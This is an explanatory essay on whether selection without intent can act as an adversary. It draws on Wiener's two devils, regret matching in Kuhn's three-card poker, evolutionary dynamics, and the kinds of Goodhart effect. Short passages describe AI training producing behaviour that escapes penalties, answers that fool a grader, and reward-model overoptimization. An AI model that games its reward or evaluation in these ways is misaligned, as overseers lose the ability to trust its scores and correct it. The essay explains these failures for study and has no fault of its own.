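# Can selection without intent act as an adversary? Wiener's two devils, Goodhart effects and evolved evasion

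## Wiener's two devils and the exception he made for germs

Natural selection and the procedure that trains a neural network, a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable settings, both produce variation and keep what does well, without planning. Yet the results can resemble an opponent's moves. A weed killer works for some years and then the weeds stop dying. Developers penalise a bad habit in a program, and further training produces a similar habit that escapes the penalty. If nobody intends anything, can such a process still be an adversary in a sense that should change how a farmer or a programmer deals with it?

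The terms for this question come from the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book for general readers that he revised in 1954, Wiener (1950) described the scientist as playing a game against disorganization. He then asked whether the scientist is playing against the Augustinian devil, who is mere disorder, or the Manichaean devil, who is a real opponent.

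The names come from a quarrel in late antiquity. The Manichaeans, followers of the third-century prophet Mani, held that good and evil are two independent powers at war. Augustine of Hippo, who belonged to the sect as a young man before leaving it for Christianity, came to think of evil as a lack of something, as darkness is a lack of light. Wiener's physics inclined him to Augustine's side. He took from the physicist Willard Gibbs a picture of the universe in which disorder is the most probable state and order survives in local pockets. He was willing to call that disorder evil, but only in Augustine's sense of a lack.

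### The five marks

The difference between the devils, Wiener says, shows in the tactics one has to use against them. His description of the Manichaean devil contains five marks:

1. He aims at victory and will use any trick to get it.
2. He keeps his policy secret.
3. He changes that policy when we begin to discover it.
4. He bluffs, which, as the mathematician John von Neumann had explained, wins some hands outright and also stops the other side from counting on his never bluffing.
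5. He punishes a single mistake.

The fifth mark of an opponent is that it looks for mistakes, wherever they happen to be. Punishing a mistake is not enough, since a cliff does that too. The mark comes from Wiener's comparison of a research physicist with a chess player. The physicist has plenty of time and doesn't have to fear that nature will learn his methods in the meantime, so what he achieves depends on his best moments. A chess player's results depend on his worst moments, because an alert opponent is waiting for him to slip. Wiener admitted to some bias here, since carelessness kept ruining his own chess.

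The Augustinian devil does none of this. Uncovering him may take everything we have, but once we do, he is more or less defeated. He is like a combination lock, which may take a thief a week to open but doesn't change its combination as the thief gets closer.

Wiener treats two tests as one. The first is practical and concerns which tactics the opponent forces on us, while the second concerns the opponent's motive. He relies on motive when he writes that the Augustinian devil will not alter a settled matter "with the mere intention of confounding us further", and that inanimate nature will not change her policy "for the deliberate purpose of confusing and frustrating us". The two tests give the same answer for a falling stone or a chess master, but something might change its ways every time we catch up with it and have no purpose in doing so. It would then be Manichaean by the practical test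 and Augustinian by the test of motive. Most of the difficulty about evolution and machine training comes from that mismatch.

Wiener had encountered the Manichaean kind of opponent in the Second World War. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview with the historian of science Peter Galison, traces the idea to the anti-aircraft predictor Wiener worked on after volunteering in September 1940. A shell took up to twenty seconds to reach a bomber, and the pilot, whom nobody on the ground could see or question, might swerve in that time. Wiener treated pilot and aircraft as one machine and forecast its path from its recent motion. This worked uncannily well for a second or two ahead but failed at ten.

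Wiener's distinction was still in use in 2017, when *Validating Computer Security Methods* applied it to computer security, a field with many real opponents. The paper uses the plainer names "adversarial" and "non-adversarial" because the religious terms may obscure their meaning. It also applies the distinction to methods, according to whether an adversary could undermine them.

### What suspicion costs

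Wiener's motto for the scientist is a remark by Albert Einstein, which Wiener translates as "The Lord is subtle, but he isn't simply mean." Wiener takes "the Lord" to mean the forces of nature, including those that people used to blame on the Devil, and he takes Einstein to be saying that these forces do not bluff. Nature can be extremely hard to decode, but it does not start jamming the signal in a new way once we have learned to read through the old one.

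Wiener returned to the remark when discussing jamming. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot and the Harvard linguist Roman Jakobson had treated communication as a game in which speaker and listener are partners against confusion, with both ordinary noise and deliberate jammers on the opposing side. In von Neumann's strict theory of games, each player assumes that the other is using the best policy available. A researcher could make the same assumption about nature to guard against any trick.

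Wiener rejects this because research takes a great deal of effort, and precautions against nonexistent tricks waste some of it. A scientist who thinks like a police detective would spend most of the day on such precautions. Wiener also finds nothing in the experience of working physicists to support the idea of a nature that actively resists interpretation, so he concludes that a physicist should be naive, even deliberately.

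Simple arithmetic underlies the argument, though Wiener does not write it down. Let *c* be the effort of guarding an experiment against trickery, *L* the loss from falling for a trick, and *p* the chance that a trick is coming. A guard that always works is worth having only when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. In physics, *p* is close to zero, and *L* is usually modest because a physicist who goes wrong can try again the next day. Against a chess master, both are large. The case for naivety therefore depends on the field, and it does not hold where tricks do turn up, whoever or whatever produces them.

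Even a real enemy does not justify unlimited suspicion. In *Cybernetics*, whose second edition (1961) has a chapter on learning machines, Wiener points out that a commander who plays as if against a perfect opponent will often act so indecisively that the result is little better than losing. Nelson knew what the enemy fleets could not do and took full advantage of it. If he had treated them as his equals at sea, he might still have won in the long run, but too slowly to blockade Napoleon. He relied on the record of these particular opponents, and the advice to judge an opponent by its record ought to hold even when the opponent is not a person.

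Wiener gives two answers to the question of how anyone knows that *p* is near zero in physics. In the cost argument he appeals to experience. A few pages later he says that no amount of demonstration could prove that nature obeys laws, and he calls Einstein's remark a statement of faith. The answers are compatible, since one can act on a good record without having proved that it must continue. But the physicist's record comes from dealing with inanimate things, so it is evidence only about them.

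### Hysteria, germs and the slide toward an enemy

Wiener himself limits the claim to inanimate nature and names two exceptions among living things. One is hysteria, an old diagnosis for bodily symptoms for which doctors could find no bodily cause. He says its displays are often aimed at an audience and intended, frequently unconsciously, to fool it. The other is the germ. Wiener writes that just when we seem to have conquered a disease, the germ may mutate and show traits that "at least appear" to come from a deliberate wish to send us back to the start.

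These exceptions differ more than Wiener says. A hysterical patient has a mind to which an unconscious intention could belong, but a germ does not. Wiener plainly knows this, since he writes "at least appear", but he does not explain what produces the appearance. He drops the subject almost at once, remarking that physicists fortunately need not worry about it.

Wiener's germ shows the third of the five marks, since it changes when we have found it out. Some real germs go further and escape the tests that doctors use to detect them. A doctor who faces a germ like Wiener's cannot treat the matter as settled and has to keep new drugs in reserve, which is roughly how one deals with a Manichaean devil. The germ is still Augustinian by the test of motive, because it has no motives, so Wiener's 1954 example is the mismatched case.

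Wiener gives a warning that also applies to talk of cunning microbes, though he aimed it at other targets. He writes that the Augustinian position is hard to maintain and tends to break down, at the slightest disturbance, into "a covert Manichaeanism". His literary example is Milton's *Paradise Lost*. If God is omnipotent and the devil is merely God's creature, the outcome of the war in heaven is never in doubt, so Milton has to give the devil a chance of winning, at least in the devil's own estimation. Wiener's political examples are communism's war on capitalism and Joseph McCarthy's America. People who believe they are fighting an army come to prize obedience above honesty and start witch hunts.

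It is a mistake to conclude that germs or trained programs intend to harm us because they keep evading our defenses. Wiener's warning is consistent with the more careful claim that something can keep evading our defenses for reasons that don't involve anyone's wishes. He needed a mechanism to support that claim, and he had one in the same book.

### Purpose with nobody behind it

A page or so after the devils, Wiener discusses the idea of progress and briefly summarizes Darwin's theory. Living things tend to vary in many directions, but they also tend to follow the pattern of their ancestors. The environment removes the badly adapted, leaving a "residual pattern" of forms that suit their surroundings more or less well. To someone who sees only the forms that remain, it looks as though the process had a purpose.

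Wiener then finds the same idea in the work of W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who wanted to explain how a brain could be a machine and still learn. In a machine with a fairly haphazard structure, states near equilibrium last a long time and states far from it soon pass. Anyone who looks later will probably find the machine in a lasting state, and may well suppose that it was heading there. Wiener ranks Ashby's idea among the great philosophical contributions of his day.

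Ashby himself drew the parallel with Darwin in *Design for a Brain* (1952). In a species, the dead cannot breed, so the successful tend to replace the unsuccessful. In a nervous system, an unstable pattern of behaviour tends to destroy itself, so stable patterns tend to replace unstable ones. Ashby calls both starting points truisms. In one of his examples, a kitten meeting a fire for the first time may walk almost into the flames, spit at them, dab at them with a paw or crouch and stalk them. Later it settles at a distance where the fire warms it neither too much nor too little. On Ashby's theory, the bad responses destroy themselves and the good one stays, without anyone having to know the right distance beforehand.

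Wiener does not apply this to the devils, but doing so is easy. When a drug enters the germ's environment, the germs it kills become the passing states and the ones it fails to kill become the residual pattern. The treatment has only sorted the germs, but to a doctor the survivors seem to have studied the drug and found its weakness. If the doctor switches drugs, the sorting begins again against the new one. The third mark can therefore appear with nobody there to notice the discovery.

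In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener starts from the Orthodox Jewish and Christian belief that the Devil is one of God's creatures. The contest in the Book of Job or *Paradise Lost* is therefore a game between a creator and his creature, and playing against an omnipotent creator looks foolish. Wiener asks whether a creator with limits, such as an engineer, can play a serious game against something he made. He answers with the example of a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM.

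A simple game-playing program scores each possible move by adding up considerations such as mobility and the number of pieces, each with a fixed weight. Wiener says such a player has a rigid personality, so anyone who finds its weak point has found it for all time. The combination lock has the same flaw. A learning program reviews finished games and shifts its weights toward those associated with winning. Three of them might move from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2. Strategies that used to beat it then stop working. After a day or so of such practice, Samuel's program beat Samuel fairly consistently until he improved his own game. The program did not have to know that he had spotted a weakness, because it learned by replacing weights that lost games with weights that won them.

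The same book also treats natural selection as learning, by the lineage instead of the individual. It bases this on three facts: offspring resemble their parents, they also differ from them in ways that their own offspring can inherit, and most of these differences lower the chance of survival while a few raise it. Wiener had already discussed the two kinds of learning together in *Cybernetics*. If a checkers program's weak points move because it learns, and a lineage also learns, then the lineage's weak points should move too. Wiener supplies both premises there but does not draw this conclusion.

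### Terms for an opponent nobody planned

A *selection process* is anything that produces variants and keeps or multiplies those that score better, whether or not a mind is involved. Jokes go through one when people retell them with small changes and repeat the versions that get a laugh, so a highly polished joke may have no author. Neural network training fits the definition a little loosely, since much of it consists of adjusting one set of numbers in whatever direction a calculation favours. Reinforcement learning fits better, because the program makes many attempts at a task and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

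*Optimization pressure* is how strongly such a process favours high scorers. An employer who hires the best of three thousand applicants applies much more of it than one who hires the best of three.

Selection usually operates on a *proxy*, a score that stands in for what people care about, as exam marks stand in for knowledge of chemistry. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener warned early on that learning machines follow instructions just as literally, and that anyone who programs one to win a war needs to know what he means by winning.

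The *overseer* is whoever tests, filters or corrects the things under selection, such as a driving examiner, a doctor, a farmer or an AI developer. An overseer may do a lot of selecting without meaning to, like the doctor whose drug selected among the germs.

Wiener's own notion of *intent* was so wide that the term needs care. In 1943 he and two colleagues defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that can be interpreted as directed to a goal. Najafi and Galison recount that the philosopher Richard Taylor replied in 1950 by asking why a clock that runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve would not count as purposeful. Wiener's side accepted that a crooked roulette wheel was purposeful, but distinguished passive things like the wheel from active ones, like a guided torpedo, that correct their own course. By that standard, a sailor can reasonably say that the torpedo is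 trying to get him.

But a population of germs also corrects its course, in a sense, so a notion of intent this broad would settle the question about selection by definition. It is better to reserve the word *intent* for choosing an act because of its foreseen effect. A parent who puts a birthday present on top of the wardrobe, knowing that the child looks under beds, intends to conceal it. A coin that has rolled under the sofa may be harder to find than the present, even though nobody hid it.

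The last distinction is between a process and its product. Dog breeding is a process without desires, although the dogs it produces have them. The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a similar distinction in *What Does AI Want?* when he discusses a moth with deceptive markings. The moth doesn't know what it is doing and its genes have no conscious intentions, but Boudry grants the genes a kind of interest, since the deception's success affects how many copies of them there will be. He argues that a large language model (a network trained to produce text) has no such stake once it is in use, because its future propagation does not depend on deceiving anyone. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures.

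Boudry's argument is about models already in use. During training, an answer that fools the grader does affect which parameter values persist, so the model's position is not so far from the moth's. A process can also produce something with abilities the process lacks, as when evolution, which has no foresight, produced Nelson, who had it. An adversary could therefore be in the process or in what it produces, and finding one in the process does not establish that there is one in the product.

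## How a rule without foresight learns to bluff

A very simple rule can adjust how often a player bluffs, and both of the reasons for bluffing that Wiener took from von Neumann depend on that frequency. Bluffing wins some pots outright, and it keeps the opponent from relying on a bet being honest. Of the five marks of the Manichaean devil, bluffing still looks the most like the work of a mind, because a poker player who bets on a worthless hand seems to need some idea of what the opponent believes.

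In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, the mathematician Harold Kuhn objected to the idea that poker can't be analyzed mathematically because it involves psychological matters such as bluffing. He reduced the deck to three cards, which made the game small enough to solve by hand, and worked out every optimal way to play.

### Kuhn's three-card game

Ann and Ben each put one chip in the pot and draw a card from a Jack, a Queen and a King. Ann acts first and either bets one more chip or checks, which means passing without a bet. If she bets, Ben can call by matching her chip or fold and lose what he has put in. If she checks, Ben can check too, or he can bet one chip, and then Ann must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

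Some decisions are easy. Nobody should call with a Jack, which can't win, or fold a King, which can't lose. Ann may as well check a Queen, because if she bet, Ben would fold a Jack and call with a King. The harder decisions are whether Ann should bet with a Jack and whether Ben should call with a Queen.

Suppose Ann bets and Ben holds the Queen. The pot has three chips, and calling costs him one. If a share *q* of Ann's bets are bluffs, calling earns him 3*q* − (1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 1 more than folding. This is zero when *q* is 1/4, so Ben then has nothing to exploit. If she bluffs less than that, he should always fold the Queen, and she wins nothing extra by betting her Kings. If she bluffs more, he should always call, and she loses two chips each time she bluffs with a Jack.

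When Ben holds the Queen, Ann is equally likely to hold the Jack or the King. So if she bets the Jack with probability *a*, she has to bet the King with probability 3*a* to keep bluffs at a quarter of her bets. Since 3*a* can't exceed 1, any *a* from 0 to 1/3 works. At *a* = 0 she never bluffs and also never opens with a King, which Kuhn calls underbidding.

Ben has only one optimal way to play. If Ann checks with a Jack, she loses one chip. If she bets, she loses two when Ben calls and wins one when he folds. Compared with checking, she risks one chip to gain two, so betting does as well as checking when he calls 2/3 of the time. Half the time he has the King and calls anyway. He therefore needs to call with the Queen 1/3 of the time, since 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. This agrees with a general formula in *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker*, under which a player facing a possible one-chip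 bluff into a pot of *K* chips should call with probability *K*/(1 + *K*).

After Ann checks, Ben always bets the King and bets the Jack 1/3 of the time, so that a quarter of the bets her Queen faces are bluffs. Her Queen calls with probability *a* + 1/3. The easiest way to check what the game is worth is to set *a* to 0 and go through the six deals:

| Ann's card | Ben's card | Ann's average result |
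|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | +1 |

The results add up to −1/3, and dividing by six gives −1/18. Ann therefore loses an average of one chip every eighteen hands, which Kuhn attributes to her having to act first. This average is the same for every *a* in the range. Neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy, so the pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*.

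The right amount of bluffing depends on the size of the bet, not on a player's nerve or temperament. Kuhn found that when the bet is smaller than the opening stake, or ante, Ann should always bet the King and sometimes the Jack. When the bet is between one and two antes, only Ben should bluff. At two antes or more, neither should. Ben's bluff with a Jack wins two antes if Ann has a Queen and folds, but loses the bet if she has the King, and she is equally likely to hold either card.

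The players don't even have to randomize. Norman's *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* describes von Neumann and Morgenstern's model of poker, in which the first player bets high and low hands and checks middling ones. The player bluffs with the same bad hands every time, and the only randomness comes from the shuffle. Norman found that this solution fails once the first player can choose among many bet sizes, but that a modified one, in which the player bluffs at random with low hands, still works.

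### A running tally of regrets

Kuhn found these frequencies by solving equations, with both players' options laid out in front of him. A rule can also get there with no picture of the opponent at all. In 2000 the economists Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, introduced such a rule, called *regret matching*. Its simplest version keeps a running total for each action *k*:

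*R*(*k*) = the sum, over all past rounds, of (what *k* would have earned against the opponent's actual move − what the player actually earned)

In the next round the rule plays *k* with probability

*p*(*k*) = *R*⁺(*k*) ÷ (the sum of *R*⁺ over all actions),

where *R*⁺ is the total if it is positive and zero if it isn't. If no total is positive, any choice will do, and equal odds are usual.

To follow the rule by hand, let Ann always bet the King and leave open only what she does with the Jack and what Ben does with the Queen when she bets. Her winnings, added up over the four deals that give her a Jack or a King, are then:

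| | Ben folds the Queen | Ben calls with the Queen |
|---|---|---|
| Ann checks the Jack | 0 | 1 |
| Ann bets the Jack | 1 | −1 |

The same four numbers appear in Kuhn's larger table where the rows and columns for these strategies cross. In equilibrium Ann bluffs 1/3 of the time and Ben calls 1/3 of the time. We can put a copy of the rule in each seat and credit each copy every round with its average result, as the pseudocode in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) does.

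In round 1, each side chooses between its two options with equal probability. With the Jack, Ann's side would have earned 1/2 by checking and 0 by betting, and the even mix earned 1/4, so its totals become +1/4 for checking and −1/4 for betting. Ben's side would have lost 1/2 by folding and nothing by calling, so its totals become +1/4 for calling and −1/4 for folding.

In round 2, then, Ann's side always checks the Jack and Ben's side always calls, so every call meets a King. Ben's side loses 1 by calling, when folding would have lost nothing, and its total for folding rises to 3/4, against 1/4 for calling. A bluff would have lost 1 when checking won 1, so Ann's total for bluffing falls to −9/4.

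In round 3, Ben's side folds three times in four. A bluff would have earned 1/2, while checking earned 1/4, so the total for bluffing rises to −2. From round 4, Ben's side folds every time, and each of those rounds adds 1 to that total. In round 7, Ann's side starts betting the Jack with probability 0.8. By round 10, Ben's side is calling again, about two times in three.

So one copy of the rule starts bluffing after the other has been folding its Queens for a while, and the other starts calling again once bluffs have become frequent. Neither copy ever represents the other or predicts what it will do.

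Hart and Mas-Colell showed that a player who uses this rule ends up doing at least as well, on average, as if they had played the best single action in every round, "no matter what the other players do". Average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. No rule can guarantee a better rate, because luck alone produces errors of that size even against an opponent who plays at fixed odds.

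When both players use the rule and one player's gain is the other's loss, the result is stronger. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) states the standard result that if neither side's average regret exceeds ε, their average strategies form an equilibrium to within 2ε. Ann's winnings are at most ε below the best she could do against Ben's average play, and Ben's losses are at most ε above the least he could manage against hers. Because her winnings are his losses, the payoffs cancel when the two shortfalls are added, so neither player could gain more than 2ε by switching strategies. In the small game above, the average frequencies after ten rounds are about 0.43 for bluffing and 0.24 for calling. They must converge to 1/3 and 1/3, the game's only equilibrium.

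Regret matching still requires knowing what the unused actions would have earned. Hart and Mas-Colell removed that requirement too in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, with a variant for a player who sees only his own actions and payoffs and doesn't know how many other players there are. It estimates what an action would have earned from the payoffs the player received when he took it. If everyone plays this way, the record of play approaches a correlated equilibrium, which is looser than a Nash equilibrium because the players' choices may be linked.

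The method also works in poker. Counterfactual regret minimization keeps a separate tally of regrets for each situation a player can face. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) traces this family of methods through Cepheus, which nearly solved two-player limit Texas hold'em, and Libratus, which beat the best humans at the no-limit game. Obscuro, the first superhuman program for a chess variant in which players can't see the whole board, uses a related solver.

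### The same arithmetic in a population

Another rule brings the arithmetic closer to biology. *Multiplicative weights* gives every action a share and raises or lowers the shares according to results:

new share = old share × (1 + ε × the action's payoff) ÷ (1 + ε × the average payoff),

where ε is a small number that sets the speed. Papadimitriou (2014) notes that researchers have discovered this rule "again and again". Like regret matching, it does about as well over time as the best single option, and it also solves games of pure conflict.

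The shares can be the probabilities of one player's actions, but they can just as well be fractions of a population. Imagine a crowd of players in Ann's seat, of whom 10% always bet the Jack and the rest always check it, facing opponents who always fold the Queen. With the payoffs above and ε at 0.1, the bluffers' share becomes 0.1 × 1.1 ÷ 1.01, or 10.9%. After another round it is 11.9%, and then 12.9%. No player in the crowd has changed its habits, yet the crowd as a whole bluffs more. (Whether such a bluff counts as deception is a separate question.)

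Subtract the old share from the new one, treat ε as a short step of time, and let the step shrink. What remains is

rate of change of a share = share × (its payoff − the average payoff),

which is the *replicator equation*, the basic equation of evolutionary game theory. Types that do better than average spread, and types that do worse dwindle. Without sex the correspondence is exact even in generation-sized steps. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, note that asexual reproduction is the same thing as multiplicative weights used by one player. In their numerical example the average fitness is 1.005, so selection without recombination takes a type with a fitness of 1.2 and a 15% share to 15% × 1.2 ÷ 1.005, or 17.9%, in one generation.

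In the hand-worked rounds, the probability of bluffing under regret matching fell to zero in round 2 and rose again in round 7. This couldn't happen under multiplicative weights, which updates each action's share by multiplying it, so a share of zero stays at zero. In the same way, a population that has lost its last bluffer needs a mutation to get one back.

Sex complicates selection because it breaks up combinations of genes that did well. In *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (2014), Chastain, Livnat and colleagues argued that selection in sexual species is nevertheless a repeated game. The players are genes, each gene's strategies are its variants, called *alleles*, and the probability of playing an allele is its frequency in the population. Their 2012 preprint, *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution*, already contains the proof. It assumes an infinite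 population, random mating, no mutation and *weak selection*, meaning that all fitness values lie within a small distance *s* of 1. The alleles of different genes then combine almost independently, so an allele's success is its average fitness over all the combinations it might occur in. Dividing that by the population's average fitness gives the multiplicative weights formula, with ε equal to *s*.

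Meir and Parkes found that the match holds for any strength of selection, and they dropped the assumption of independent alleles, which the population's own dynamics violate. Chastain and colleagues had claimed that sexual evolution maximizes a certain quantity, but Meir and Parkes showed that this follows merely from the process settling down, whichever equilibrium it reaches.

The genes in the theorem are playing a coordination game. They all receive the same payoff, the fitness of the organism they share, so none of them has an opponent to bluff. The theorem establishes that selection can carry out a learning rule, but bluffing also requires conflicting payoffs, like those of a parasite and its host. The replicator equation also behaves differently when payoffs are opposed. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* compares the two situations and finds the outcome hard to predict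 in games such as Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. Adaptation is much easier when interests align.

### Opponents that react

Learning theory makes a distinction similar to the one between Wiener's two devils. An *oblivious* adversary, such as Wiener's combination lock, has all its moves fixed in advance, however harmful they are, while an *adaptive* one chooses each move based on what the learner has done so far.

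Hart and Mas-Colell define regret as the gain from having played differently while everything else "remained unchanged". That comparison is right for a lock or the weather, which don't react to the player, but an opponent who reacts would have responded differently to a different move.

Suppose two shops each charge a high or a low price. Each earns 3 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. The rival copies whatever our shop charged last week. If our shop always charges the low price, so does the rival, and our shop earns 1 a week. It would have earned 0 by charging the high price against those same rival prices, so its regret is zero. But if it had always charged the high price, the rival would have copied it and our shop would have earned 3 a week. Some theorists therefore use *policy regret*,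 which accounts for how the opponent would have responded.

The problem is much milder in a game of pure conflict, such as poker. Against any mixture of moves an opponent has used, some fixed action would have earned at least the value of the game, so a player with little regret can't have fallen far below that value. This holds only if the opponent doesn't see the learner's random choice before moving, and if the learner uses a rule that guarantees little regret against any opponent. Hart and Mas-Colell's main procedure, which tends to repeat its last move, unlike the one worked above, lacks this guarantee. They acknowledge that adversaries who knew a player was using it could keep the player's regrets from falling to zero.

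A learning rule is also an adaptive adversary to whoever plays against it. Someone who noticed in round 5 that Ann's side never bluffs, and folded every Queen from then on, would have been right for only two more rounds. Each fold adds to the bluff's total, so acting on the discovery brings the bluff back.

### What the rule still needs

The rule needs a lot of repetition. A person who has read Kuhn can play the first hand correctly, whereas regret matching starts by choosing each action with equal probability and then swings between extremes in the early rounds.

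The lurching may never stop, since the guarantees above apply to average play. Cai (2023) reports in *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games* that several commonly used variants fail to settle in their latest play, even in a game where each player has three actions. Li and Huang (2026) report in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* that some of these variants can oscillate forever. They also proved that a newer variant, which sets its step size by the length of its list of regrets, does settle in every two-player game of pure conflict that can be written as a table. Nguyen and colleagues constructed a game in which one rule settles if the players update in turn but not if they update at the same time.

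This matters more for selection than for poker programs. A programmer can store the average strategy and play that, though this requires keeping a second copy. A population of germs has no such copy, so its opponents face its current strategy. Where selection does produce something like bluffing, we should therefore expect the rate to swing above and below the ideal quarter more often than it stays there, and an alert opponent could exploit the swings.

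Finally, the rule needs moves and payoffs supplied from outside. Poker programs are given both before they start, and the rule only adjusts how often each move is used. In nature, mutation supplies the moves and survival does the scoring, but the rule depends on them just as much. If Kuhn had set the bet at three chips instead of one, regret matching would have stopped bluffing after the first round and never resumed.

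## Goodhart effects: what selection on an imperfect measure does

The payoffs in Kuhn's game were chips, which are what poker players want. Most selection processes must use a proxy instead. A video site, for example, can count clicks far more easily than it can find out whether people were glad they watched.

The economist Charles Goodhart pointed out in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The idea is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A *Goodhart effect* occurs when selection on a proxy weakens or reverses the proxy's link to what it stands for.

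### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort these effects into four kinds by their cause.

*Regressional* Goodhart effects come from noise. If a score is the true value plus a random error, high scorers tend to have both a high true value and a lucky error. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The recruits will probably be better than average, but not as good as their height suggests. This is a pure case of the Augustinian devil, since the errors existed before anyone started selecting and don't change afterwards.

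In the *extremal* kind, selection leads to cases so unusual that the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so a formula that predicts damage from its readings will fail in the worst storms. There is no opponent here either, but selection for extreme scores keeps moving candidates toward the range where the relationship fails.

In the *causal* kind, the overseer's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Someone who picks a windy site and crowds it with windmills will slow the wind that made the site attractive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a version with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better. A reward model that has learned to use length will then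 score long answers higher, and selecting on its scores produces answers that are longer but not better.

In the causal kind of Goodhart effect, our discovery of the relationship does not change it. The windmills would slow the wind just as much if their builder had never measured it. This kind still looks the most like Wiener's third mark, because the relationship changes just when we have found it and begun to use it.

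Only the *adversarial* kind needs another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. An agent can also exploit a measure without changing it. Suppose a judge marks essays on quality but gives some credit for polish. A firm that knows this can put its advertisements in the most polished essays, and the judge will unintentionally select advertisements. This agent is Manichaean by both of Wiener's tests.

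The first two kinds require only selection pressure, and Manheim and Garrabrant count evolution as one source of it. A population of germs can therefore produce both.

### The best of a thousand

The size of the regressional effect is easy to calculate in the simplest case. Let *V* be a candidate's true value and *X* the error in measuring it, so that the proxy is *U* = *V* + *X*. *V* and *X* are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

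The variances add up to 2, so the standard deviation of *U* is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Because *V* and *X* have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, each is expected to make up half of any given total. The winner's expected true value is therefore half its score, about 2.3.

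| Number of candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Highest true value in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

As selection increases, the gap between the winner's score and its true value grows from 1.1 to 3.4, but the winner's true value also rises. An overseer who knows how large the errors usually are can halve every score and be right on average, which is why Demski and Garrabrant consider this the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat. But halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so the same candidate still wins.

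Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign. Among the very highest scorers, the correlation between score and true value shrinks toward zero, but the expected true value still rises with the score. They show that this also holds when the normal errors depend on the true value, as long as the true values vary more than the errors do. With normal distributions, the expected true value is a straight-line function of the score, so if a higher score predicts a higher true value among ordinary candidates, it also does so among extreme ones.

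### When the errors have heavy tails

The outcome changes if very large errors are more common than under a bell curve. Suppose half of a large batch of candidates are good, with a true value of +1, and half are bad, with a true value of −1. The overseer keeps every candidate whose score reaches a threshold *t*, so a good candidate needs an error of at least *t* − 1 and a bad one needs at least *t* + 1. Suppose also that the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number *x* with probability 1/*x*².

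| Threshold | Share of candidates kept | Share of those kept who are good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 56% | 90% |
| 3 | 16% | 80% |
| 10 | 1% | 60% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 51% |

Mild selection works very well, but harder selection gradually undoes the benefit. Good candidates' two-point advantage matters a great deal when the threshold is 3 and hardly at all when it is 100. Nearly everyone who passes a threshold of 100 has had an enormous error, and errors that large are almost as likely for bad candidates as for good ones.

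With other kinds of error, good candidates keep their advantage as the threshold rises. If the chance of an error above *x* falls exponentially, as *e*^(−*x*), good candidates are about 7.4 times as likely to pass as bad ones at every threshold above 1, so 88% of those kept are good at any such threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that a similar plateau appears when true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With standard normal errors, the advantage grows with the threshold, and at a threshold of 3 more than 99% of those kept are good.

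Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of the table. As the threshold *t* rises, the expected true value of the selected candidates falls back to that of an unselected candidate if four conditions hold:

1. *V* and *X* are independent.
2. *V* has a finite mean.
3. *X* is *subexponential*. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent draws of the error, then P(*X*₁ + *X*₂ > *x*) ÷ P(*X* > *x*) approaches 2 as *x* grows.
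4. *V* has a sufficiently lighter tail than *X*. For some *p* greater than 1, *t*^*p* × P(*V* > *t*) ÷ P(*X* > *t*) approaches 0 as *t* grows.

Under the third condition, a very large total nearly always comes from one very large part. If two strangers have a combined height of over four metres, they are probably both tall. If they have a combined fortune of a billion pounds, one of them probably has nearly all of it. Measurement errors meet the condition if they are distributed like fortunes rather than heights.

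Kwa and colleagues also prove that stricter selection can raise the expected true value without limit. This happens when the true value *V* and the error *X* are independent, *V* has a finite mean and no upper limit, and P(*X* > *t* + 1) ÷ P(*X* > *t*) approaches 0 as *t* grows. Normally distributed errors meet the last condition.

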